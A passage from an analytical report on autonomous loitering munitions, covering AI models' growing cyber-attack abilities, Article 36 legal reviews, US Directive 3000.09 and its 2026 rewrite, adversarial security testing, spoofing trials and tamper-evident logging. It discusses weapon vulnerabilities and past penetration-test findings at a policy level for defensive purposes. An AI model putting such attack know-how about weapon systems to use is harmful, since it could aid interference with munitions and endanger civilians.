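States will not be the only ones with these abilities for long. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than in most of 2025. Anyone can run open-weight models without the developer's safeguards. The comparison only included closed models released up to February 2026, so it is unclear whether open-weight models will match the later jumps in closed models' abilities as quickly.

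None of these tests involved a weapon, and what AISI simulated was much closer to a contractor's office network than to a munition in flight. An intruder in a contractor's network might reach the source code, the build server and perhaps a signing key, so the first effect on weapons may come through the firms that make them.

The trend also affects how a ministry should word its requirements. A contract might require the munition to withstand six weeks of attack by an expert, or about 240 working hours. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours. If models can already do that task reliably, the contract's test is 20 times longer than what they can manage, a gap of about 4.3 doublings. They would close it in about 20 months if each doubling takes 4.7 months, and in just under three years if each takes eight. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, and a 240-hour task may be difficult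 in ways that a 12-hour one is not. Even so, a munition that passes the test might face cheap AI attackers of the same standard before the army has received the full order.

A proved property holds up better. Two of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found for Irregular, in a database and a browser, were memory errors, which the HACMS programming methods rule out. If the munition discards every message without a valid tag, and a proof covers the program that does this, a thousand times more hours won't help an attacker find a mistake in that program. The attacker will instead look for a false assumption in the proof. A requirement should therefore state the property and list the assumptions behind it.

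The hardware must also have room for protections that do not exist yet. The Little Bird's original mission computer had an old processor without the features that seL4 needed to isolate its compartments, so Boeing had to replace it. Such a replacement is manageable for one helicopter, but for 20,000 munitions in storage it could cost more than the munitions are worth. Spare memory, a replaceable processor board and room for longer keys would add to the initial price of each munition. An army that chooses not to pay for them should set a date for retiring the weapon.

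The senior officer who approves a munition may hold the post for three years, while the munition stays in a depot for thirty. The signing key should therefore belong to the post and pass to each successor with a recorded handover. The successor also needs the power to withdraw an approval that an earlier officer gave when attackers were less capable, even if that leaves the army without the munition for a while.

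## Legal reviews and national approval before development and before fielding

An officer who signs for the munition's threshold accepts its error rates on behalf of the army. The government must separately determine, through a legal review, whether the army could lawfully use a weapon with those error rates. Some governments also require approval from senior officials. These officials may reject a lawful weapon because it is unreliable, but they should never approve an unlawful one.

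### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, Australia, China and Russia. The United States has not joined, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews under Directive 3000.09. The duty to review weapons falls on governments, not manufacturers. A country that imports a weapon has to review it even if the exporting country already has, because the two may have joined different treaties and plan to use the weapon in different places. An importer that cannot see the training data will find the review hard to carry out.

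The article applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, so a single review just before purchase comes too late. A lawyer who reads the munition's draft requirement can point out that it requires 90% detection but sets no limit on false alarms, which can be corrected at that stage by adding one sentence. Once the ministry has bought 300 munitions, everyone involved has a reason to want the lawyer to find no problems.

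Much of the legal review of an ordinary weapon concerns its warhead. A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon also needs evidence about the tasks its software takes over from a person.

| Legal question | What the reviewer needs to know about the munition |
|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban it, or would it cause unnecessary suffering? | The type of explosive and fragments, as for any other munition |
| Can the army direct it at a specific military target? | Both error rates on each setting, the civilian objects that share the target profile, and the mix of objects where the army plans to use it |
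| Can the army limit its effects? | The smallest area and shortest time it accepts, how wrong its calculated position can be, and what it does when it loses contact |
| Can a commander take the precautions that the law requires? | What the display shows, how long an operator has to abort, and which settings a captain can change |

A reviewing lawyer could easily misread these figures, because a munition that looks accurate on a test range may be wrong most of the time in a district with few radar vehicles. The lawyer therefore needs independent engineering advice, just like the officer who signs for the threshold.

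A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, a request for changes, or refusal. Approval with conditions suits the munition best, because the review must determine whether its use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", and the danger varies with the surroundings. The lawyer might allow the loose setting only over empty desert and require an operator with a working link near towns. These conditions belong on the page that the captain signs before launch, because they are useless if they stay in a ministry file. A favourable review does not make every attack lawful, so the captain still has to judge the particular target and the danger to civilians nearby.

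Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review, what evidence is enough, or whether anyone outside the government may see the result. The expert group's paragraph on legal reviews became firmer during the last negotiations, but no published account suggests that it settles these questions.

### When a software update needs a new review

US Department of Defense policy requires a legal review when the department intends to modify an autonomous weapon. Senior officials must also approve the modified version if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval.

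This test would work well for most changes to the munition. A radio software fix that cannot affect targeting would not need new approval, but a retrained model or a wider frequency range in the target profile probably would.

The word "substantially" is hard to apply when changes are small and frequent. Suppose that ten updates each raise the strict setting's false alarm rate by a tenth. No single update looks important, but together they multiply the rate by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, raising it from 0.1% to 0.26%. Among 20 radar vehicles and 980 other objects, the munition would then select about 2.5 wrong objects for every 16 correct ones. Roughly one strike in seven would hit the wrong object, compared with one in 17 when the lawyer approved the weapon. The ministry should therefore compare every update with the last version that a lawyer examined, rather than with the previous version.

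A weapon can also become more dangerous when nobody has changed it. If an enemy acquires a better transmitter for false satellite signals, the munition is more likely to leave the valley even though its software is the same. The American test applies to modified versions, so it would not clearly require new approval. The directive does require the armed services to monitor changes in the operating environment and decide whether they need more tests. A lawyer who had relied on the earlier results would have good reason to ask for those from any further tests.

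Before fielding, American officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The requirement is sensible because a munition that mistakes weather radars for enemy radars needs quick correction. But engineers can then also change the weapon faster than lawyers can review it. The responsible officer could help by withholding the signature on each new targeting model until the lawyer has given an opinion.

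### Whether weakness to spoofing is a legal matter

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. If false signals can divert a munition from an empty valley to a town, attacks with it may be indiscriminate for both reasons.

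The best argument against considering spoofing in a legal review is that a state need not foresee every misuse of a weapon. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I ties the review to a weapon's normal or expected use, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Someone who accepts this argument could treat spoofing as misuse by the enemy and leave it to the engineers.

But weapons are normally used against enemies, who try to deceive them. During several recent wars, airliners and merchant ships nearby regularly received false satellite signals. The American directive likewise requires confidence that weapons will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A review that assumed accurate satellite signals throughout would examine the munition in conditions the army doesn't expect.

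Guided bombs also miss when an enemy interferes with their navigation, and few lawyers would call every satellite-guided bomb unlawful. But a bomb that loses its signal usually lands near where the crew aimed it, while a deceived loitering munition may search the wrong place for an hour, with its camera and software working, until something there matches the target profile. The reviewer should therefore ask how far the munition can stray and what it might attack there, as well as how often it misses.

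In most cases the lawyer would approve the weapon with conditions rather than reject it. Suppose tests find that false signals can shift the munition's calculated position by up to 400 metres before it detects the error. The lawyer could require commanders to leave at least 400 metres, plus the blast radius, between the edge of the permitted area and the nearest place where they expect civilians. If the munition had no way to detect the error and could stray ten kilometres, the same rule would leave very few lawful uses in a populated country. The lawyer needs a measured limit on the effect of deception, but not proof that the weapon can never be deceived.

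The legal review should also cover the weaknesses of a weapon's radio link and state what kind of enemy is assumed to be able to exploit them. Lawyers do not reject a rifle because a thief might steal it and shoot a civilian, and the theft of a munition from a depot is similarly a problem for guards and locks. But when a hacker redirects a munition in flight, the army has already begun an attack and has a duty to take precautions in it. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that an enemy can retarget it by radio cannot ensure that it stays on the chosen target.

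### The two approvals in Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 was the first major update of the policy since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original. The revision does not ban autonomous weapons, and experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) saw it as a clearer route to approval.

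Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group supports these officials and includes representatives of the department's lawyers, testers and AI office.

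| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force | Demonstrations have shown that equipment, training and doctrine allow this |
| Security | The design includes anti-tamper mechanisms and cyber-security | The protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, use and surroundings |
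| Tests | Plans cover possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

Formal development begins only after engineers have produced a preliminary design, or at the equivalent milestone for the largest programmes. By then the munition's sponsor has written the requirement, and the engineers have probably chosen the sensors and the radio. The officials therefore have a real design to examine and can still demand changes before production, but they would have to challenge choices other people had already made. The directive does not name anyone who must sign for the threshold or the training data.

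American commanders may use an autonomous weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. If the officials approved the munition for open country, a general who sent it over a city would break department policy. None of the three officials is in the operational chain of command, which runs from the president through the defence secretary to the combatant commanders. Their conditions reach a captain only through doctrine, training and orders.

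Besides jamming and spoofing, the directive lists cyber-attacks, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain as possible causes of failure. It also requires protections that match the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This requirement is more demanding than principle (f) because officials have to verify that the protections exist. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, but the directive gives no figure for those levels. It makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so a figure could exist elsewhere.

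### Weapons that avoid senior review

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the two approvals. A supervised system that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, such as the close-in gun on a warship, is exempt if it targets objects and not people. Supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. The department's guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt.

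The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The loitering munition searches for a class of vehicle, so it would need both approvals.

A munition's manufacturer might avoid senior review by adding a confirmation button. If an operator must approve every target, the munition is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. If it also has a setting that lets it continue alone when the radio fails, it has an autonomous mode and the exemption should not apply. However, the exemption depends on whether a mode is "intended" to function autonomously, and a contractor might call the setting an emergency backup. Jamming would then regularly put the munition into a mode that no senior official had examined.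 The CCW expert group's approach would close this gap because its definition depends on what a system can do.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them. A waiver would be useful, for example, when troops face a new weapon and a defence against it is nearly ready. It covers the senior approvals and the checks that belong to them, including the check that a legal review has been done. The services must still obtain that review, because their duty to do so appears in a different part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover.

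### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, summarised a Washington Post report as saying that no new version had appeared by the end of September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. Unless it has replaced the directive without announcing it, the 2023 rules still apply.

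The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means people can monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what a captain needs from an abort link. Robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. A chain of command is a properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a "lawful objective". This definition could cover a procurement official as well as a general, but the memorandum does not apply it to either.

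The policy in the memorandum, which the new directive must follow, does not mention human judgement over the use of force, the central phrase in both earlier versions of the directive. Its paragraph on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for civil liberties and privacy. Only the general requirement that AI systems comply with applicable laws covers the lawful use of weapons. The president has not told the Pentagon to keep the phrase on human judgement, but it could do so because nothing in the memorandum forbids it.

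The memorandum is stricter than the 2023 directive about control by outsiders. It requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. This requirement follows the dispute with Anthropic, and it would prohibit the kind of hidden off-switch that an arms exporter might want. It would also help legal reviewers, who could not otherwise be sure that the fielded model was the one they had reviewed.

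A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid rewrite if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than changing them wholesale. A clearer rule for weapons that change mode when they lose contact would be a useful start.

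Because of the delay, the department still requires rigorous reliability tests, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, even though American diplomats in Geneva helped to remove requirements for predictable and reliable operation from the expert group's text. The Washington Post noticed a similar overlap between the directive and the deleted passages, according to RTVI. A government may reasonably want to set such rules for itself without committing to them internationally, but the domestic rules are then the only ones left, and a defence secretary can change them without any other country's consent.

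### Faster approvals for drones and counter-drone weapons

Other American changes have moved ahead of the directive. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines for nominating a commander, creating careers in robotics and discussing new purchasing powers with Congress, but lists no milestone for a revised Directive 3000.09.

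The Pentagon office preparing the command will also try out a purchasing process that connects operators with manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This process would not avoid the second approval under the present directive, because "fielding" covers operational use under any purchasing method, including prototypes. It does not cover tests, exercises or experiments, so an office that runs frequent trials will have to decide when a trial near a battlefield has become operational use.

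Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that Congress has been considering its own rules. According to National Law Review, a Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a robotic systems command with authority over operational testing. In October it was unclear whether the final bill would include this provision. A command that wants a weapon quickly would be a poor sole judge of whether the weapon works, so the officials who approve fielding would need test results from someone else.

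The pressure on lawyers is clearest in a Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons from autumn 2026. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's announcement. Under the memorandum, legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information, and parts of the department should share completed reviews. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk, and if they have not acted within 30 days, the applicant notifies the defence secretary's office. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, so some details may have changed.

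Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a jammer that another service has already reviewed, but it is very little for a gun that uses new software to choose among flying objects. A careful lawyer could refuse to start the ten-day period until the software's error rates are available. Supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from senior review, so for a counter-drone gun of that kind, the legal review may be the main outside check on its targeting software.

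The memorandum also requires officials who refuse to let a unit use a counter-drone system to explain why in writing and send the explanation to a task force whose purpose is to get the weapons into use. A record of refusals would be valuable, but the announcement mentions no similar duty for approvals. Approval therefore takes less effort than refusal, even when the evidence is weak.

### British, Australian and Chinese approaches

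Britain's rules for military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, November 2024). Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The Ministry of Defence's wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The difference could affect a design, because an operator who watches twelve munitions on a map has some oversight but has control only if he or she can stop one in time. NATO's principles, which also apply to Britain, call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility.

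Like the American directive, all these formulas rely on the word "appropriate" to settle the decisive question. But the United States also names the officials who must be satisfied and lists what they must verify. A British project team that took only the phrase "appropriate human oversight" from its rules would have no obvious way to fail the standard.

Australia's "system of control" puts less weight on a single approval. Design, testing, legal review, training and orders each restrict what a weapon may do, so people at one stage may catch a mistake made at another. If a lawyer overlooks the weather radar, a trainer who has seen one at an airfield might still ask about it. This is an advantage over a system that depends on a single decision by three officials. But, as the group Article 36 pointed out, everyone may expect someone else to catch the error.

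In a 2022 working paper for the CCW expert group, China listed five features of the weapons it considers unacceptable: they are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. It described acceptable weapons as ones that remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time.

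The captain can suspend the loitering munition while its radio works. When an enemy jams the radio, nobody can, but the munition has a timer, does not learn in flight and may be quite accurate. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the jammed munition is not unacceptable, but it does not meet China's test for an acceptable weapon either. The paper does not explain how a Chinese official should decide such a case, and China has published little about who carries out its legal reviews.

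### What is known of practice

Most parties to Additional Protocol I have never described a procedure for reviewing weapons. Older estimates put the number of states with a formal procedure at around 20. Others may review weapons informally or buy only weapons that their allies have examined, but outsiders have no way to check. A government with no procedure would be unlikely to review a machine-learning model well at short notice.

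Even where a procedure exists, its results rarely become public. According to Human Rights Watch, a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, published seven years after the first American directive, found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. Later that year, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had been, were or would be subject to the review.

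The silence has several possible explanations. The exemptions may have covered nearly everything the United States wanted to field, or the services may have avoided proposing weapons that needed approval. According to NDTV, a Pentagon official said in 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is correct, few AI weapons would have reached the fielding review. Officials may also have approved or refused weapons in secret. Nobody outside the government can tell whether reviewers have ever refused approval or sent a design back because it was vulnerable to spoofing.

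Some indirect evidence comes from GAO, the congressional auditors, who questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, although the 2023 directive makes monitoring a condition for fielding an autonomous weapon. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

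The answers suggest that a senior official who asks for proof of monitoring could find that the project team never planned any. However, the sample was only ten projects, some of them at an early stage and not all of them weapons. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles.

Governments have a strong reason to keep the details of legal reviews secret. A review that explained how far false signals could push a munition off course would help an enemy interfere with it. But a ministry could publish how many weapons it reviewed in a year and how many it approved, restricted, sent back or refused, without naming any of them. A low number of refusals could still be consistent with careful review, since a lawyer may get a dangerous design changed long before the final decision. Several years with no changes, conditions or refusals would be harder to reconcile with careful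 review.

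## Testing the safeguards against an attacker

The officials who approve the loitering munition rely on results from two kinds of test. A reliability test measures how often the munition fails under conditions not designed to make it fail. In a security test, skilled people search for conditions that make it fail, as an enemy would. A munition can fly thousands of reliability trials without a fault and still have a flaw that an enemy could exploit on every launch.

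### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose testers fly n independent trials and the munition never attacks a wrong object. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and after 3,000, that it is below 1 in 1,000. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1 in 630.

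A contractor can make this calculation unreliable by trying repeatedly. A munition that fails once in 1,000 flights on average has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the contractor submits ten slightly different versions, each with that failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The ministry should therefore count every attempt, including any that the contractor calls a rehearsal.

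The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the army's actual flights, and an enemy can make those flights different. Suppose one radio message in four billion crashes the program that checks the permitted area. If each trial includes one random message, 3,000 trials have less than a one in a million chance of revealing the flaw. But an enemy who finds that message by studying a captured munition can send it every time. The failure rate then rises from almost zero to almost 100%, although the munition has not changed.

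Accidental failures also tend to come one at a time. If 1 in 1,000 munitions fails, an army that launches 300 has about a one in four chance of at least one failure, but an enemy with a working attack could use it against all 300 in an afternoon.

The bound is still useful for an attack that testers can repeat. If they transmit one kind of false satellite signal in 300 varied trials and the munition never attacks outside its area, that signal probably works less than 1% of the time. But a slightly different signal might always work, and testers can find attacks they don't know about only by searching for them.

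### What American attack teams found

The best public evidence on such searches is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. GAO reviewed security test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected major weapons and interviewed testers and officials from nine programme offices. It kept the weapons' names secret.

Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could endanger a mission. In one case, two testers gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Other teams found default passwords on the internet that nobody had changed. One team could watch the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system.

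Many operators did not notice the test teams' attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity conspicuous. When a team forced a system to restart, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. Several systems had logged the attacks, but the operators had not read the logs.

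Many programme officials still told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a security assessment. Some pointed to the protections they had installed. Others dismissed the test results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that enemies don't have the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra access helps testers imitate a more capable attacker.

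The officials' objection has merit because a break-in that relies on the design documents does not show how likely an enemy is to succeed without them. The objection is much weaker for a loitering munition, because the enemy can study duds. Other test conditions made attacks harder. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Another team could not attack the contractor's network, which the weapon used. The tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts.

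These results are old, and the programmes may have corrected the flaws before fielding, but correction was unreliable. One team found that a programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials blamed contractor error.

### Security that nobody put in the contract

A contractor has to deliver only what the contract requires. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the Pentagon was testing more during development than it had before 2018, but that three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had no cyber-security requirements in those contracts when they were awarded. According to Defense Daily, the five programmes were a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile, and none of the contracts set criteria for accepting or rejecting the contractor's security work. HSToday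 reported that contractors told GAO that requests for proposals often used phrases such as "be cyber resilient", which gave them too little information to design a system.

A contract for the munition could instead require it to discard every order that lacks a valid authentication tag. The contract could also give an independent team the source code, ten munitions and eight weeks to make one accept a forged order, and let the army refuse delivery if the team succeeds. The contractor would then know what to build, and both sides would know what counts as failure.

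GAO recommended in 2021 that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write guidance on such contract terms. The Army did so in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs by the end of fiscal year 2028. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to Hegseth, still listed the Navy's guidance among the actions that needed his attention.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed key cyber-security assessments before the relevant milestones. Of 19 fast-track programmes, which are meant to take no more than five years, only four had completed the assessments or planned to do so before moving to the next stage. The B-52 bomber's engine and radar modernisation programmes each plan to hold two key security tests after production starts, when there is less time and money to fix any problems.

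Staff losses will make this harder to correct. GAO asked 48 programmes about their acquisition workforce, and 40 reported problems. One programme office lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them.

The department has written guidance on testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and its *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) covers tests of autonomous systems during development. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) requires security tests before every decision to authorise a system's operation. This manual took effect too late to influence GAO's 2026 figures, but it may improve later ones if programmes have people to run the tests.

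### Choosing the enemy and the attack team

A test programme needs a threat model, a written description of the attackers that the weapon must withstand. American testers distinguish three kinds of attacker. Remote users have neither permission nor physical access, "near-siders" have physical access without permission, and insiders have both. For the munition, these might be a soldier with a transmitter, a visitor to the depot, and a technician who loads target profiles. One weapon in GAO's 2018 study kept out remote users but not near-siders or insiders.

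The sponsor should not write the description of the attackers alone, since the munition is easier to approve if the imagined enemy is weak. Intelligence staff could draft it, and the senior officer who signs for the munition could also sign the description. It should cover how much time each attacker has and what they know. For a weapon that will land in enemy territory, the drafters should assume that the enemy has a complete munition and several months to study it.

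Under the Department of War's manual, the test team must be independent of the weapon's developers. Organisational independence is not enough if the programme manager sets the team's budget and edits its report. The team should report directly to the officials who approve fielding. It should also start by retesting every weakness that earlier teams found, because the contractor may not have fixed them.

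Two teams that work separately can give a rough idea of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, including four that the first team also found. The second team has then found a third of the first team's weaknesses. If its 10 are also a third of all the weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 18, which leaves about 12. The real number is probably higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones. Officials who see only a list of 18 corrected weaknesses may think the work is finished.

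### Trials with jamming and false signals

The munition's safeguards have to work together because an enemy can jam the radio link, send false satellite signals, imitate a target, or combine these, which makes seven possible attacks. If each attack can start during the search, after a target is selected, or during the dive, there are 21 cases. Flying each case ten times would take 210 flights, but ten flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate for that case is probably below about 26%. To show that it is probably below 1% in every case, the army would need about 6,300 flights without a failure.

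Few ministries would pay for that, so most trials have to take place in a laboratory or a simulator. Engineers can connect the real flight computer to equipment that supplies imitation camera pictures and satellite signals, and run thousands of simulated flights. Field trials, with inert warheads and a separate means of ending the flight, are then mainly used to check the laboratory results.

The operators have to take part in the test as well. If they know that the testers will jam the link at ten o'clock, their reactions reveal little about how they would respond to a real attack. The testers should keep the time secret, and measure how long the operators take to notice the attack and whether an abort order still arrives before the deadline. The test should also include long periods without an attack, so that the operators have time to grow bored with false alarms.

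One wrong strike should count as a failure, whatever the average test result. If false input to a single sensor is enough to cause a strike, the engineers need to find out why before anyone calculates a failure rate.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator can run a million flights in a weekend. If none fails, the 3/n rule gives a failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for the signals, vehicles and attacks that the programmers thought to simulate. If they wrongly assumed that navigation errors are independent, for example, the simulated munition will detect false positions better than a real one.

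To check the simulator, testers can write down its predictions before each series of field trials. If it predicts that the munition will detect a false position within 400 metres and the real munition takes 900, the engineers must correct the simulator and discard the results that depended on the error. They must then test the corrected simulator against new flights, because a match with the flights used to correct it would not confirm its accuracy.

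No amount of computing power would let testers try every input. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel pictures in 256 shades of grey has about 24,000 digits. The Pentagon's test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. Testers have to choose which pictures to test, and an enemy will look for one they didn't choose.

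### Testing again after a change

A clean trial record applies to the version that was tested, so if engineers retrain the targeting model, 3,000 clean flights with the old model no longer support a bound on the new model's failure rate. Some evidence still applies, such as measurements of how far the wings bend, but the ministry has to show why the change could not have affected what was measured.

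Repeating every test after each change would be slow. Officials from one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. In the meantime, weapons may operate with known weaknesses. The amount of retesting should therefore depend on what the change can affect.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
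| A fix to the radio software, isolated from targeting | Every earlier radio attack, the abort order, and the barrier around the software |
| A retrained targeting model | Both error rates on unseen pictures, every known decoy and pattern, and a new series of flights |
| A new operator display | Trials with ordinary crews, including attacks they do not expect |
| A new enemy transmitter, with no change to the munition | Trials against its signals |

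Testers can automate most of the first three retests if they keep a library of past attacks and recorded flights. The Department of War's manual extends security testing to systems changed after they enter service, and it allows new test requirements when threats change.

The contractor should never see all the test pictures. Engineers who know them can train the model until it recognises those pictures well and others badly. Even if the pictures stay secret, engineers learn something from each pass or fail, so the testers need to replace them regularly.

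### A written argument that someone can attack

After a year of testing, the approving officials may receive 5,000 pages of results. An assurance case makes these usable by setting out a claim, the reasons for believing it and the evidence for each reason. For the munition, one claim might be that false satellite signals alone cannot make it attack outside the permitted area. This claim depends on several smaller ones.

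| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The munition detects a false position before the error exceeds 400 metres | Laboratory trials, checked by flights | A signal that drifts more slowly than the testers tried |
| It moves the boundary inward by the possible error | A mathematical proof of the boundary program | A wrong estimate of the possible error |
| It refuses targets beyond the new boundary | The same proof, and flights with decoys outside the area | A false position for the target |
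| Nobody can switch these checks off | The attack team's report | A stolen signing key |

The last column is the most useful. An official who sees there that the result depends on the slowest drift the testers tried can ask them to test a slower one.

The contractor knows the design best and will probably write the first draft of the argument, and it has a strong incentive to make that draft persuasive. The ministry should pay someone else to write the opposing case, with access to the same evidence. If the critic finds no serious gap, officials will have more reason for confidence than a longer document from the contractor would give them. They should also set a date to review the argument again.

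### What the munition must record

Suppose the munition hits a bus outside the valley. Investigators have to find out whether the cause was a design fault, a crew mistake or enemy interference. The calculated positions and the final decision are not enough to tell, since both can look normal after spoofing.

The munition should record its decisions and the inputs to them. The record should include the hash of each program and of the threshold file, the signed mission parameters, every order received with the key that authenticated it, and every order rejected. It should list positions from satellites, inertial sensors and terrain matching separately. For each selected object, it should include the camera image, the radar reading and both scores. The control station should record what the operator's screen displayed and when the operator pressed each button.

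| What the records contain | Where it points |
|---|---|
| Approved software and genuine sensor readings, but a high score for a bus | A fault in the target profile or the model |
| A permitted area that includes the road, signed by the captain | An error in planning, or a map that misled the captain |
| A valid order to change the target, with no matching action at the captain's station | An intruder or a stolen key |
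| Satellite and inertial positions that drift apart without an alarm | False signals, and a detection limit that was too loose |

In the last case, an enemy may have sent the signals, but the engineers chose the limit that let them through. Investigators who find an intruder should therefore also check whether the munition had the required protection.

An explosion will usually destroy the munition's own copy of its log, so the munition should transmit a summary while the link works. At one kilobyte a second, a two-hour flight would produce only about seven megabytes, plus a few pictures. If jamming blocks the link, the munition can store the summary and send it when contact returns. If contact never returns, investigators will have only the launch records, any wreckage and any footage from other cameras. A sponsor who wants the munition to attack without a link should accept that some attacks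 will be impossible to explain, and the approving officials should know this in advance.

### Protecting the record

An intruder who can change the munition's target may also try to change its log, and so might a unit that made a mistake. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every hash that follows. The protected chip signs the latest hash every few seconds.

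Someone could still delete the end of the log, or rebuild the chain with a stolen key. To limit this, the control station can send the latest signed hash during the flight to someone outside the unit, such as a military inspector, who doesn't need to see the log at that point. If the unit later hands over a log with a different hash, the inspector will know that someone has changed it.

Hashing the log entries doesn't help if the intruder controls the program that writes them, because a false entry can have a valid hash. The logging program should run in its own compartment and receive sensor readings directly, not through the targeting software. Other programs should be able to add entries but not erase them. Times should come from the onboard clock, not from satellites.

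The log also needs encryption, because the enemy may find it in the wreckage and learn which objects the munition recognises. The munition can encrypt entries with a public key so that only investigators at home can read them.

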